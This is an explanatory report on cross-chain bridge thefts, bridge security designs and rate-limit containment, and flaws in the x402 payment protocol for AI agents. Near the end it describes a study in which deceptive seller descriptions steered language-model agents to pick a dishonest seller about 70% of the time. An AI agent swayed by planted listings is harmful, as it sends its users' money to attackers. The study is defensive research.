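
Nobody refilled the escrow at Multichain, the bridge that one party controlled. The worst damage was on Fantom, a blockchain that relied on Multichain's wrapped tokens for most of its outside money. Rekt's *Multichain* reports that the wrapped versions of ether, bitcoin and the dollar tokens USDC, USDT and DAI all lost their peg in July 2023. Circle's reserves backed the original USDC but not Multichain's copies of it.

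Fantom's own coin, FTM, did not depend on the bridge for its existence. The Fantom Foundation pointed out in The Block's *Multichain issues urgent warning amid $126 million asset outflow* that Multichain had never issued or managed it. BeInCrypto describes traders getting out by selling dollar tokens on Fantom for about 70 cents, buying FTM and sending it to exchanges. One trader reportedly lost about $200,000 this way. Geist Finance, a lending service on Fantom, put the value of Multichain's tokens at 22% of the originals and told users that the losses were irreversible. No operator was left to organise a share-out, so holders raced to sell on the market rather than to redeem. If the lower price came later, as seems likely, people who sold early lost about 30% and those who waited lost 78%.

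The value of assets in Fantom's applications fell from $200 million to $67 million, according to The Daily Hodl (2023). The drop includes both wrapped tokens that became nearly worthless when they lost their backing and sound assets that owners moved elsewhere because they had lost confidence. The Fantom Foundation and its staff also held some of the wrapped tokens. Andre Cronje, a leading Fantom developer, said the foundation was talking to Circle, Tether and others about issuing their tokens directly on Fantom, which would have removed the need for bridged copies.

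The Daily Hodl reports that attackers took at least $126 million from Multichain's Fantom bridge. The Fantom Foundation puts the total theft across all chains at more than $210 million and its own ecosystem's share at about a third, or $70 million. The foundation does not explain how its ecosystem's loss relates to the larger amount taken from the Fantom bridge.

The Fantom Foundation sued after Multichain's former directors and staff failed to respond, and won a default judgment in January 2024. It argued that Multichain's user agreement had promised a system that no single person could control. The judgment covers only the foundation's own losses. The foundation said its larger aim was to have a court wind up Multichain and appoint a liquidator, who could recover missing or frozen assets and divide them among everyone the theft had harmed.

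## Which designs and safeguards would have reduced the losses?

Multichain's users turned out to depend on a single party. Some designers have aimed for a bridge whose users need to trust only the two blockchains themselves, but computer scientists have proved that no bridge can do without trust altogether. Even so, simulated replays of past thefts suggest that a limit on withdrawals and a way to stop them would have saved more than 95% of the stolen money.

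### Can a bridge work without trust?

Zamyatin, Al-Bassam and colleagues (2021) proved in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge") that two blockchains cannot communicate correctly without a trusted third party, which is a person, company or committee that both sides rely on to act honestly. They call this result "contrary to common beliefs in the blockchain community".

The proof treats a transfer as two transactions, one on each chain. It requires that both go through if both sides follow the rules, that neither go through without the other, and that nobody who follows the rules wait forever. Two strangers could use a protocol that guaranteed all this to exchange any two digital items without the risk that only one of them delivers. Earlier research had shown that no protocol can guarantee such a fair exchange without a third party when there is no limit on how long messages take to arrive,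 so no bridge protocol can meet all three requirements under those conditions either.

Suppose Alice has locked her coins on chain A and is waiting for a payment on chain B. The payer may have disappeared, or the payment may just be late. If the contract returns Alice's coins, she ends up with both the coins and the payment if it arrives later, but if the contract keeps them and the payment never arrives, she has neither. When delays have no upper limit, no waiting period is long enough to be sure that the payment isn't just late.

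Designers can rely on a third party or assume that messages arrive within a known time. Van Glabbeek, Gramoli and Tholoniat (2019) designed a payment protocol that always finishes within a fixed period, then proved that no protocol can guarantee payment without such a timing assumption. *The tradeoffs of cross-chain communication*, an essay by lsankar.eth, argues that neither choice is always better. A third party may turn dishonest, and somebody with enough money at stake may find a way to delay messages.

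*A Survey on Blockchain Interoperability* (2020) explains that the "third party" in this proof can be a blockchain's own consensus. The result therefore allows bridges that have no signers of their own.

The result also concerns unfinished transfers more than theft. A contract on chain B can mint tokens only after it receives proof of a deposit, but it cannot make anyone deliver that proof. *Horizon* (2021), a design for a proof-based bridge, gives this job to the user, who has the most to lose from a delay, and adds an insurer in case the user's computer crashes halfway. But most of the money in the theft catalogues disappeared when a bridge approved a payment it should have refused.

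### A swap with two deadlines

A hash-time-locked swap relies on timing instead of a third party. Suppose Alice has 100 coins on chain A, Bob has 100 coins of equal value on chain B, and they want to trade. In the version that Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, describe, the trade has four steps:

1. Alice picks a secret number and computes its fingerprint. She locks her coins in a contract on chain A that pays Bob if he presents the secret within 48 hours, and otherwise returns the coins to her.
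2. Bob locks his coins in a contract on chain B with the same fingerprint. It pays Alice if she presents the secret within 24 hours, and otherwise returns the coins to him.
3. Alice presents the secret on chain B and takes Bob's coins. The secret is now on a public ledger.
4. Bob reads the secret, presents it on chain A and takes Alice's coins.

Neither contract needs information about the other chain. Each one only checks a secret number against a fingerprint, and Bob carries that number from one chain to the other himself.

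The two contracts need different deadlines. If both expired after 24 hours, Alice could take Bob's coins in the last minute, and Bob would have no time to use the secret to claim her coins before they were returned to her. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) shows that longer chains of trades need longer deadlines. With three traders, the first contract must stay open for six times as long as it takes one trader to act and another to notice. Xue and Herlihy suggest allowing about 12 hours for that, so the first trader's assets could stay locked for three days.

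The gap between the deadlines protects Bob only if he can get a transaction onto chain A in time. If he is offline for too long, or chain A is too congested, Alice can end up with both sets of coins. Xue and Herlihy assume that nobody can block the chains.

A trader can also do harm without stealing anything. After Alice locks her coins, Bob can wait to see how their price moves. If it falls by 10%, he can drop out without losing anything. Alice gets her coins back after 48 hours, but she cannot sell them in the meantime and bears any further fall. If the price rises, Bob goes ahead and keeps the gain. Once Bob has locked his own coins, Alice has the same choice, and he may have to wait up to 24 hours to get them back if she drops out. Xue and Herlihy call this a sore loser attack.

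The proposed remedy is a deposit that compensates whoever is left waiting. Suppose Alice wants $3 for the risk of having her coins locked, and Bob wants $2. Bob deposits $3 on chain A. The contract on chain A cannot read chain B, so if Alice's coins go unclaimed, it cannot determine who dropped out and pays Bob's $3 to Alice either way. Alice therefore deposits $5 on chain B, which goes to Bob if he has locked his coins and she fails to claim them. If Alice drops out, Bob receives $5 and loses $3, which leaves him with the $2 he wanted.

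Either trader can still abandon the deal while they are making these deposits, but then only the small deposits are locked. The traders can protect large deposits by making smaller ones first, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

Swaps have no shared escrow, so one attack could not take hundreds of millions of dollars from thousands of people. But each trader has to find somebody who wants the opposite trade. Notland, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 bridges in another *SoK* and concluded that swaps scale poorly and cannot support a bridge on their own. A swap also creates no wrapped tokens and cannot carry an instruction to a contract on another chain.

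### Checking the other chain's proofs

Some bridges replace outside signers with a light client, a program that follows a blockchain using only its block headers. The contract on chain B checks that enough of chain A's validators signed a header before using that header to verify a Merkle proof of the deposit. Checking many signatures on a blockchain is expensive, so other bridges check them off-chain and send the contract a short zero-knowledge proof that they are valid.

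A bridge of this kind would have had no bridge validators' keys for Ronin's attacker to steal. The altered servers at KelpDAO could report a transfer that never happened, but they could not have supplied a valid proof of it.

The security of bridges that check proofs on the chain depends on their code as well as on the two blockchains. *Bitcoin Cross-Chain Bridge* (2025) considers only the blockchains when it calls these bridges trustless. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) warns that light-client bridges spread their checks across several programming languages and cryptographic libraries, and a mistake in any of them can let a false proof through.

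Faulty proof-checking code caused the thefts at Hyperbridge and BNB Chain. The BNB Chain theft is the second-largest loss in the catalogue by Ahmadvand and colleagues. The catalogue also lists a $7 million loss in January 2026 at SagaEVM, whose bridge used IBC, a protocol that relies on light clients. The attacker passed forged deposits through a program built into the chain itself.

Researchers caught other flaws in time. Azad and colleagues describe one in a Polygon bridge that could have exposed $850 million. Polygon fixed it and paid the person who reported it $2 million.

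A valid proof can also lead to a loss if the deposit it confirms later drops out of chain A's history. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) addresses this problem by adding financial safeguards instead of trying to improve the proof.

Many bridges also keep an upgrade key for emergencies. Anyone who steals it can replace the code that checks the proofs, so users still depend on whoever holds the key.

Secure hardware can also verify messages. A protected chip runs the checking program and signs a statement of the result. *Crossroads* (Austgen, Vilardell and Juels, 2026) treats such chips only as an extra layer of defence, because recent attacks have produced forged statements. The table compares these designs with swaps and with the waiting period that Nomad used.

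| How the bridge or swap works | What users rely on | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside signers approve each message | Enough signers are honest, independent and correctly informed | Stolen keys at Ronin, false data at KelpDAO |
| A contract checks the other chain's proofs | The other chain's validators and the checking code | Faulty code at BNB Chain and Hyperbridge |
| Messages wait so that watchers can object | One honest watcher acts in time, and the code enforces the wait | Unproven messages skipped the wait at Nomad |
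| Secure hardware confirms the result | The chip's maker and its defences against tampering | Forged statements from chips |
| Two traders swap directly | Messages arrive before the deadlines | One trader drops out and the other's coins stay locked |

The theft catalogues leave out bridges that were never robbed, so they cannot show which design fails least often. Checking proofs instead of relying on signers would have prevented the thefts of signers' keys, which cost about $1.1 billion, but not coding errors like the one at BNB Chain, which alone cost about half as much. A bridge therefore needs some protection that works even when its main check fails.

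### Limiting what a thief can take

Two controls do most of the work of containment. A rate limit caps how much can leave the bridge in a given period, and an emergency stop halts all withdrawals. Ahmadvand and colleagues show that together they put a ceiling on any theft:

loss ≤ min(V, C + r × t)

A rate limit on withdrawals caps the loss at min(V, C + rt), where V is the total value at risk, C is the allowance available when the theft begins, r is the rate at which the allowance refills, and t is the time until somebody stops the bridge. The attacker can take C at once and then only as much as the refill permits, up to the total the bridge holds.

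With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, a thief can take at most about $1.04 million in an hour or $2 million in a day. Ronin's operators took six days to notice the theft, so this limit would have capped the loss at $7 million instead of more than $500 million.

A bridge needs both a limit and a stop. The false message at KelpDAO released 116,500 rsETH in one payment, so a stop alone would have come too late. Even with a limit of $1 million a day, an undetected attacker could still take $366 million in a year.

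### Replaying the thefts

Ahmadvand and colleagues simulated the 65 of their 72 catalogued incidents that involved losses, to estimate how much money different controls would have saved. They used each bridge's post-mortem to describe who held which keys, how many signatures a payment needed, and by which routes money could leave. They gave the simulated attacker the same advantages as the real one, such as stolen keys or a coding flaw. They then ran each attack with different controls in place, using a program that explores every state the simulated bridge could reach.

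| Controls in the simulation | Remaining losses | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.52 billion | – |
| Rate limit and emergency stop | $123 million | 28.6-fold |
| Full containment: the same, plus a 48-hour delay on privileged changes | $120 million | 29.3-fold |
| All controls | $33 million | 105-fold |
| All controls, but the stop takes a day | about $60 million | 59-fold |
| All controls, but with a $5 million allowance and a one-day stop | about $196 million | 18-fold |

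The stop takes one hour unless the table gives another time. "All controls" means that preventive checks, such as independent signers and replay protection, apply to configuration failures in addition to containment. Only containment applies to code bugs. The preventive checks completely block 28 of the 29 configuration failures. They don't help with the other one, the hijacking of the Celer bridge's website, because users there sent their money straight to the attacker.

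Containment alone removes 96.6% of the losses, and adding every other control raises this only to 99.1%. Most of the money was lost in a few very large thefts, so almost any firm ceiling greatly reduces the total. Even the weakest setting in the table, a $5 million allowance with a one-day stop, removes about 94% of losses.

The containment figure also suggests that some money in the simulation leaves by routes the limit does not cover. If the limit had held each of the 65 thefts to $1.04 million, total losses would have been at most $68 million, not $120 million.

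### Spotting weak bridges in advance

The controls come from the researchers' scoring system for live bridges, which asks 26 questions about who holds the keys, how the bridge checks messages, what limits apply and how the off-chain systems work. Each answer earns between one and five points. Any of five fatal weaknesses reduces the whole bridge to the lowest score:

- A weakly protected key can upgrade the bridge or move its escrow without at least an hour's delay.
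- Half the signers or fewer can approve a payment, or one party controls too many of them.
- The bridge can mint tokens without a verified message or proper backing.
- Nobody can confirm that a contract's code matches its published source.
- The signers rely on a single data provider, or continue when a check fails.

At least one of these weaknesses was present in 28 of the 29 configuration failures. To test whether the weaknesses could have been spotted in advance, the researchers looked only at blockchain data from before each attack. The weakness was already visible in 21 of the 29 failures, which account for $1.34 billion of the $1.59 billion lost. Of the eight off-chain weaknesses, five were in relay software that accepted false events, two involved one operator keeping the signing keys in one place, and one involved Celer's website.

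The researchers knew which bridges had been robbed and checked for the weakness that each post-mortem named, so their results don't show that the same checks would have predicted the thefts. If the figures that Kelp cited are right, about 1,250 LayerZero applications had the same single-verifier setting as KelpDAO, and most of them have had no known theft. KelpDAO's users could have learned from the warning that their money was at risk, but not that their bridge would be robbed next.

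The score can also be too harsh. When the researchers shared their results, bridge operators most often objected that several people may protect an account off-chain even if it looks like a single key on the blockchain. Blockchain data can't show whether this is true, so the researchers kept the single-key findings but marked them as uncertain.

The team also built an AI agent that applies the scoring system to unfamiliar bridges. The agent can read blockchain data but has no credentials, and separate software rejects any claim that the recorded data does not support. In one test, the researchers gave the agent the contract addresses of eight hacked bridges and data from before each attack, and it identified the relevant weakness in all eight.

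The test was small, however, and in four cases the weakness was a missing rate limit, which makes a theft larger but does not cause it. The language model's training data may also have included reports of these thefts.

### What the simulation takes for granted

Some of the controls succeed almost by definition. In the simulation, an independent signer is one that the attacker has not compromised, so adding one always blocks a theft that depends on stolen signing keys. Real operators have to find such a signer, and Kelp and LayerZero still disagree about whether the available verifiers were independent. Another control blocks every privileged change, which defeats an attacker who has stolen an upgrade key but also prevents anyone from repairing the bridge. Verus lost money twice through the same flaw because it had not fixed the code after the first theft.

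The researchers also chose the controls with hindsight. They acknowledge that they built the list of fatal weaknesses from the same thefts they tested it on, so the results show that it describes past failures but not whether it can predict new ones. The scored questions apply to bridges that rely on a committee of signers. Light clients and bridges with waiting periods would need different questions.

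Future attackers would also know about the limits. The simulated attackers take as much as they can before the stop, but a patient attacker could stay below the limit and make the withdrawals look like ordinary traffic. A theft of $1 million a day that went unnoticed for a month would total about $31 million.

The loss bound holds only if the attacker cannot raise the limit or cancel the stop. If one stolen key can do either, the attacker can take everything. The limit must also cover every way out of the bridge. In 9 of the 36 code bugs in the simulation, the attacker exploited standing approvals, which let a contract move tokens from users' own accounts, and did not touch the bridge's escrow. A limit on the escrow alone would not have applied to these attacks.

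Delays on privileged changes are meant to protect the controls themselves. Ahmadvand and colleagues have timings for seven thefts that followed such a change, and in four of them the attacker emptied the bridge within an hour of it. At DIMO, a network for vehicle data, it took 24 seconds. No person could have responded to an alert that quickly, but a 48-hour delay would have given defenders time to cancel the change.

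But a delay helps only if somebody is watching. At Yala, an attacker used an old key to connect the token to a counterfeit contract 32 days before the theft. At EvoDeFi, the operator created the roles that were used to empty the escrow more than five months later. Both changes gave far more than 48 hours' warning, and nobody acted on it. A delay on the owner's key also does nothing when the attacker doesn't need that key. At Poly Network, the attacker replaced the signers with an ordinary cross-chain message.

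### What honest users would pay

Limits also slow people who are moving their own money. KelpDAO's escrow held about $292 million. With the simulation's allowance of $1 million a day, its holders would have needed 291 days to withdraw everything, and anyone moving $3 million would have had to wait or split the transfer. A rival or a vandal could block other users by using up the allowance each day with their own transfers.

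The scoring system is less strict than the simulation. A bridge gets full marks if it lets at most 5% of its backing leave in 24 hours, which for KelpDAO would have been $14.6 million. If half of that were the starting allowance and half the daily refill, a theft stopped after an hour would have cost about $7.6 million, 97% less than the actual loss, and honest holders would have needed 39 days to withdraw everything. An operator can therefore choose a much looser limit than the one in the simulation and keep most of the benefit in a very large theft. A limit of that size would make no difference to the typical theft of about $4 million.

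The waiting would be hardest during a panic. After the KelpDAO theft, people who had never owned rsETH could not withdraw their money from Aave because it lacked the funds to pay them. A rate limit can similarly stop people from withdrawing from a bridge whose backing is intact, if rumours of a theft make everyone try to leave at once.

Whoever controls an emergency stop can also trap everyone's money, whether by mistake, under government pressure or to extort a payment. If the same key can upgrade the contracts, a thief who steals it can take over the bridge as well as stop it. Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore advise operators to keep the keys that stop a bridge separate from those that move its assets. Austgen and colleagues suggest a security council that can freeze funds if the signing committee is compromised.

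A stop is hard to design well. The scoring system marks down one that a single account controls, because one thief or one mistake can trigger it, and one that needs every member of a group to agree, because one absent member can prevent it. The best score goes to an automatic stop or to a group that can act even when a few members are absent. A stop that can last forever earns at most three points out of five unless users have another way to withdraw, since they would lose as much from a permanent freeze as from a theft.

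## Do payment protocols for AI agents fail in the same ways?

x402 is a protocol that lets software, including AI agents, pay for a service as part of an ordinary web request. The seller's server hands over data or computing on the strength of evidence about a payment on a blockchain, much as a bridge releases coins on the strength of evidence about a deposit. Researchers who tested x402 in 2026 found the main bridge faults in it: missing binding, reuse, action before finality and heavy reliance on an intermediary. They also found some weaknesses that bridges do not have.

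Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests that the researchers ran with their own accounts and small sums. None of the studies documents a large theft through x402, and the theft involving the agents Grok and Bankr exploited delegated authority, not a payment protocol. However, the lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because the blockchain usually has no record of a seller delivering data without being paid.

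### How an agent pays

Suppose an AI agent needs a weather forecast that costs one cent. A typical purchase has five steps:

1. The agent's software requests the forecast. The seller's server replies with the price, the coin and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
2. The agent's software signs an authorization to move one cent to that address. The authorization includes an expiry time and a unique number.
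3. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, an outside service that checks the signature, the buyer's balance and the seller's terms.
4. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
5. The server sends the forecast.

The facilitator acts as both relayer and verifier, so the seller doesn't have to run any blockchain software. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three facilitators handled 71% of x402 traffic in mid-May 2026. Coinbase, the exchange that created x402, handled 32.7%, Dexter 24.7% and PayAI 13.5%.

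Some sellers don't wait for the fourth step. They start work, or even deliver, as soon as the facilitator approves the authorization, because settlement on a blockchain takes longer than a web request. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approval to the hold that a hotel places on a guest's credit card. The card issuer guarantees the hold, but nobody guarantees an x402 payment between approval and settlement. After settlement, the buyer cannot reverse the payment.

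### Rival protocols and actual use

x402 reached its second version in December 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*, and the Linux Foundation now governs it, OpenZeppelin (2026) notes. Its rivals cover partly different ground. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides evidence that a user authorised an agent's purchase, and it can use x402 for the payment itself. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain firm Tempo, handles payments between machines in ordinary money or stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Dune, a data company that sells through MPP, explains that an agent can authorise a spending limit once and then make many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each. Visa has contributed a card version of MPP. Visa's own Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in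 2025, helps merchants tell genuine shopping agents from other automated visitors. Of these four, x402 has by far the most traffic, according to Ling and colleagues.

It is also the only one of the main protocols whose whole volume is visible on public blockchains, as Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the analysis firm TRM Labs. Hodge counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million since May 2025, an average of about 26 cents. Hodge then removed people paying themselves, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million, about half the value. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like payments by AI agents. The range is wide because payments by agents and by simple scripts look the same on a blockchain. Hodge's test may also miss agents that buy one service repeatedly.

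Other estimates count different things. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a widely quoted figure of $24 million in 30 days, from x402's own website, with the about $3 million that the data firm Allium found on blockchains. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment of the same technical form, even if no known facilitator handled it. Almost all of the $2.6 billion went through a single bridge. By any of these estimates, agents have so far moved little money through x402.

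### Five rules for a safe payment

Ling and colleagues tested x402 against five rules, which they drew from its specification, earlier research on payment security and vendors' documentation. In the formulas below, r is the item or service, P(r) is its price, T is the payment on the blockchain, σ is the buyer's signed authorization and n is its unique number.

| Rule | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
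| Payment integrity | Every delivery has a confirmed payment from the buyer to the seller | delivered(r) ⇒ a confirmed T exists with sender(T) = buyer and receiver(T) = seller |
| Value consistency | The payment covers the price | value(T) ≥ P(r) |
| Context binding | An authorization is valid only for the item it was meant to buy | verify(σ, r) ⇒ item(σ) = r |
| Authorization uniqueness | Each authorization buys one delivery | deliveries(n) ≤ 1 |
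| Execution conservation | Costly work starts only after the money is confirmed or locked | cost(r) > ε ⇒ status(T) is confirmed or locked |

The symbol ε stands for a cost too small to matter. Payment integrity requires only that some payment exist, so without the uniqueness rule a single payment could justify any number of deliveries. Bridges need their one-to-one rule between deposits and mints for the same reason.

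x402's specification supports the first four rules, but only earlier research supports execution conservation. The protocol allows sellers to take the risk of starting work early.

Ling and colleagues also classify the flaws by where they lie. They place a flaw in the protocol if every implementation that follows the specification inherits it, in the software kits if a better kit could avoid it, and in the deployment if a seller could avoid it with the same kit.

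| Flaw | Where it lies | Rules it breaks | Closest bridge fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment for one item is accepted for another at the same price | Protocol | Context binding | Missing binding |
| Simultaneous requests get several deliveries for one payment | Software kits | Authorization uniqueness | Replay |
| The work costs more than the buyer's allowance can cover | Protocol | Value consistency, execution conservation | Minting before the coins are locked |
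| The seller delivers faster than the facilitator can settle | Deployment | Payment integrity, execution conservation | Action before finality |
| The price cannot reflect hidden computing | Deployment | Value consistency, execution conservation | None |

### Payments that are not tied to one purpose

In x402's fixed-price scheme, the buyer signs the recipient, the amount, the validity period and a unique number, but not the item. Ling and colleagues set up a seller with two items at the same price, and in all 100 attempts a payment authorized for one item bought the other. The signed message lacked a field, as in several bridge thefts, but the consequences are milder. The seller still receives the right amount but loses control over what it sells. For example, a buyer might obtain an item that was sold out or had stricter access rules.

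The official software kits did not make up for the missing field. Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's kits for four programming languages and found that two didn't check the item at all. The Java kit compared it with a label that the buyer could change, because the signature did not cover it. The Go kit left the whole check to the facilitator, which could not determine which item the buyer had requested. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, audited three families of kits, including two from other developers, and found that none of them tied a payment to an item.

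In June 2026 Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services and found that 331 of 868 hosts (38%) offered at least two items at the same price. Those sellers met the conditions for the flaw, but the count doesn't show how many would have accepted the wrong payment. Calling this a "protocol" flaw is also slightly too strong, because sellers have a partial remedy. The signature covers the receiving address, so a seller could use a different address for each item.

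The fixed-price authorization also doesn't specify who may submit it to the blockchain. If someone else sees it and submits it first, the money still goes to the seller, but the facilitator's own attempt fails because the unique number has already been used. The server then acts as if the buyer hasn't paid. Li and colleagues confirmed this against a live service on a test network, where coins have no value. The buyer paid 0.0001 test USDC and received nothing. A bridge that locked Alice's coins and never minted her tokens would harm her in the same way. An attacker gains nothing directly, so the fault is more useful for disruption than for theft.

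Lan and colleagues, cited by Ling and colleagues, report gaps in AP2's replay protection and binding that closely resemble those in x402.

### One payment, many deliveries

USDC's contract accepts the unique number in each payment authorization only once, so a buyer cannot pay twice with the same authorization. This protects the buyer's balance, but the contract doesn't record whether the seller's server has already delivered. The server needs its own record of used authorizations and must add each one before delivering. With x402, the blockchain keeps such a list but the seller may not, whereas both of Omni Bridge's chains kept one.

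Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a live service on a test network. In the worst round, the service delivered 248 times and collected $0.001 once. In their laboratory tests, a server that kept no record of payments delivered every time it received the same payment (5, 10 or 50 times). Adding a record stopped the extra deliveries.

Coinbase's facilitator did much better on Base, a blockchain linked to Ethereum, with real money. Ling and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests against their own seller account. In three rounds, the server delivered twice for one payment, but never more than twice. Three cases are too few for a precise rate, but they show that the problem also occurs outside badly built test services.

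A developer also reported a real incident to the x402 project, in which four out of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of payment. Ling and colleagues treat the report as independent confirmation of their finding. The incident appears to have been a malfunction, not a theft.

Reusing a payment authorization can cost the buyer money under x402's variable-price scheme, which suits services such as AI text generation, whose cost depends on the length of the answer. The buyer signs a spending ceiling, and the seller deducts from it as needed. The deductions have no unique numbers, so someone who copies the authorization can use up the rest of the buyer's allowance. In tests by Ling and colleagues, a $1 ceiling and a price of one cent per call left room for up to 99 unauthorised calls. Few services use this scheme. The June catalogue listed 39, and 16 responded when the researchers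 checked.

### Delivery before the money arrives

An x402 seller that delivers before the payment is final can go unpaid, much as a bridge that mints too early can issue unbacked tokens. Li and colleagues measured this risk as part of tests that made more than 25,000 requests in 48 configurations. Even with an honest facilitator, the server delivered without lasting payment in up to 5.18% of cases.

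That figure says little about how often real sellers lose money this way, because the researchers chose the failure rate themselves. Their model gives the probability of an unpaid delivery as

P(unpaid delivery) ≥ P(the chain reverses the payment) × P(delivery comes before the payment enters a block)

The researchers set the chance of a reversal at 5%. If the server nearly always delivers first, the result has to be close to 5%. With 5,000 requests in each condition, chance alone would move it by about 0.6 percentage points either way. The result was 4.70% with a shorter network delay and 5.18% with a longer one, so the test does not show that the delay made a difference. They saw no natural reversals on the public test network.

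Waiting for more blocks removed almost all of the risk in the model, but waiting for 12 blocks took about 25 seconds. If the payment for a one-cent forecast has a 5% chance of reversal, the expected loss is 0.05 cents per sale, which many sellers would accept to keep the service fast. Li and colleagues therefore recommend waiting for at least three blocks for items under $1 and at least 12 for items over $10. This reasoning does not work for a bridge, because a single false deposit may release everything in escrow.

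This calculation works only for failures that happen at random, because buyers who can cause a failure can repeat it as often as they like. Ling and colleagues tested a variable-price AI service from the company Thirdweb. The service checked only that the buyer's allowance exceeded a small minimum, and it did not set the money aside. When a single request cost more than the allowance, the service delivered the full answer and could not collect any payment.

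In a larger test of the same service, Ling and colleagues made 50 simultaneous requests with an allowance of one cent. The service delivered answers worth about 4.7 cents but collected payment for only four requests, totaling about a tenth of a cent. The researchers blame the 46 failed payments on the allowance running out. But the service had drawn only about a tenth of the allowance, so something else probably contributed.

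A limit on settlements may have been involved. Thirdweb's default settings allowed ten settlements a second but placed no matching limit on approvals. In a separate test at 50 requests a second, the service answered all 50 and collected payment for five, losing about 87% of the value it delivered. Unlike a bridge's rate limit, this one restricted incoming payments while the service kept delivering goods. Ling and colleagues recommend refusing a request at the start if the system may be unable to collect payment for it.

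Some software kits had simpler faults. Wang and colleagues examined seven official Coinbase kits for sellers, and none could undo work, such as placing an order, if the payment later failed. One version of the kit for Flask, a tool for building websites in Python, delivered the item whether or not settlement succeeded. Ling and colleagues found that Flask code also skipped settlement when a server redirected the buyer to a file stored elsewhere. Eight comparable official kits did not skip settlement in this way, so the fault was a coding mistake rather than a result of the protocol.

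Sellers of long AI answers can contain the loss without making buyers wait for the whole payment. Ling and colleagues propose collecting payment at regular checkpoints and stopping if one fails:

loss from one interrupted answer ≤ price per token × tokens between checkpoints

A token here is a short piece of text, not a digital coin. With a checkpoint every 1,000 tokens, a seller could lose at most $0.001 in the researchers' test. The checkpoints cap losses as a rate limit caps a bridge theft, but on a smaller scale. Combined with the researchers' other controls for sellers, they stopped all 500 attempted attacks and added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request. The researchers designed both the controls and the attacks, so outside attackers might do better.

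### Trusting the facilitator

In laboratory tests by Li and colleagues, a dishonest facilitator could make a server deliver without payment every time. The server relied on the facilitator's reports, just as KelpDAO's bridge relied on its single verifier. In a fixed-price payment, however, the facilitator can't redirect the buyer's money to itself, because the buyer's signature fixes the amount and the recipient. A seller can protect itself against false reports by checking the blockchain directly before delivering.

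Honest facilitators make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues tested 15 of them, which together handle 99% of x402 transactions, against eight rules. The rules require a facilitator to reject any payment that does not match the seller's terms, lacks a genuine signature, has expired, cannot settle or is not worth the fee. The facilitator must also repeat its checks before settlement, report success only after settlement, cap the fees it pays, and carry out only the actions that a payment requires. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and all eight rules were broken at least once. The researchers counted 49 violations, which amounted to 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

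The most common risks were free deliveries and inflated transaction fees, which the facilitator pays. The most serious was theft of the facilitator's own assets, which was possible at some of the busiest facilitators. An attacker could add instructions to a transaction, and a facilitator that didn't check that it contained only a payment would use its own authority to carry them out. Such a facilitator is a confused deputy, like the manager contract at Poly Network, and the remedy for both is a strict list of permitted actions.

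Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of harm in 119 million x402 transactions. Facilitators had spent more than $202,000 on fees, including $5,800 on payments that failed. The records don't distinguish attacks from ordinary errors, so the researchers treat the figures only as evidence of risk.

A mistake is more serious when many sellers depend on the same operator. On Base, Ling and colleagues traced the settlements of 195 of 263 active sellers (74%) to the same infrastructure, which suggests a single operator, though they could not confirm this. If that operator's checks failed, most active sellers on Base would be exposed at once, however carefully each had set up its own server. Bridges that relied on LayerZero's verifier had the same problem.

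### Weaknesses that bridges do not have

Unlike a bridge contract, an AI agent may have to choose a seller before it pays. x402 has a catalogue for this, called Bazaar, where sellers write their own descriptions. Li and colleagues built an imitation of its search system from a public list of services and added one dishonest seller with a carefully written description to each of 12 categories. Three language models then made 540 choices. They picked the dishonest seller in 71.8%, 69.4% and 68.8% of cases. Random choice from a full shortlist of ten would have picked it 10% of the time.

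The researchers also tested plausible but less carefully written listings. With one such listing per category, agents chose it 27.5% of the time. With five under different names, they chose one of the five 60.2% of the time. Competition reduced the effect, with five false listings drawing at most 20% of choices in the crowded category of cryptocurrency services but 93.3% for document services. These results come from a simulated marketplace, and both the real catalogue's ranking and newer models could produce different figures. Binding, replay protection and finality offer no defence against false listings, because the payment can still send the right amount to exactly the seller the agent chose.

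Another difference is that buyers can copy data, whereas a blockchain keeps a single record of who holds each coin. Web servers often store copies of recent pages to answer repeated requests faster. When Li and colleagues placed a common type of storage server in front of a paid service, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the stored copy. A standard instruction not to store the page reduced that number to zero, but none of the kits they audited added it automatically. They found the same weakness at one live test service.

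Pricing is harder to fix. Many AI models generate hidden "thinking" tokens before they answer, and the seller pays for them, but the buyer sees only the final text. Suppose an answer costs the seller one cent if the model does no hidden work and nine cents if it does the maximum. If the seller bases the price only on the visible answer, honest and dishonest buyers pay the same.

| Price | How much an honest buyer overpays | Seller's cost for a dishonest buyer, relative to the price |
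|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1 × (no overpayment) | 9 × |
| 3 cents | 3 × | 3 × |
| 9 cents | 9 × | 1 × (no loss) |

The two numbers in each row always multiply to nine. If P is the price, C_min the lowest cost and C_max the highest, then

(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min

The price cancels out, so changing it only shifts the burden from one side to the other. Ling and colleagues write Θ for the largest ratio of hidden to visible tokens and show that C_max / C_min is at least 1 + Θ. At least one of the two numbers must therefore be √(1 + Θ) or more. In the example, Θ is 8, so at least one of them must be 3 or more.

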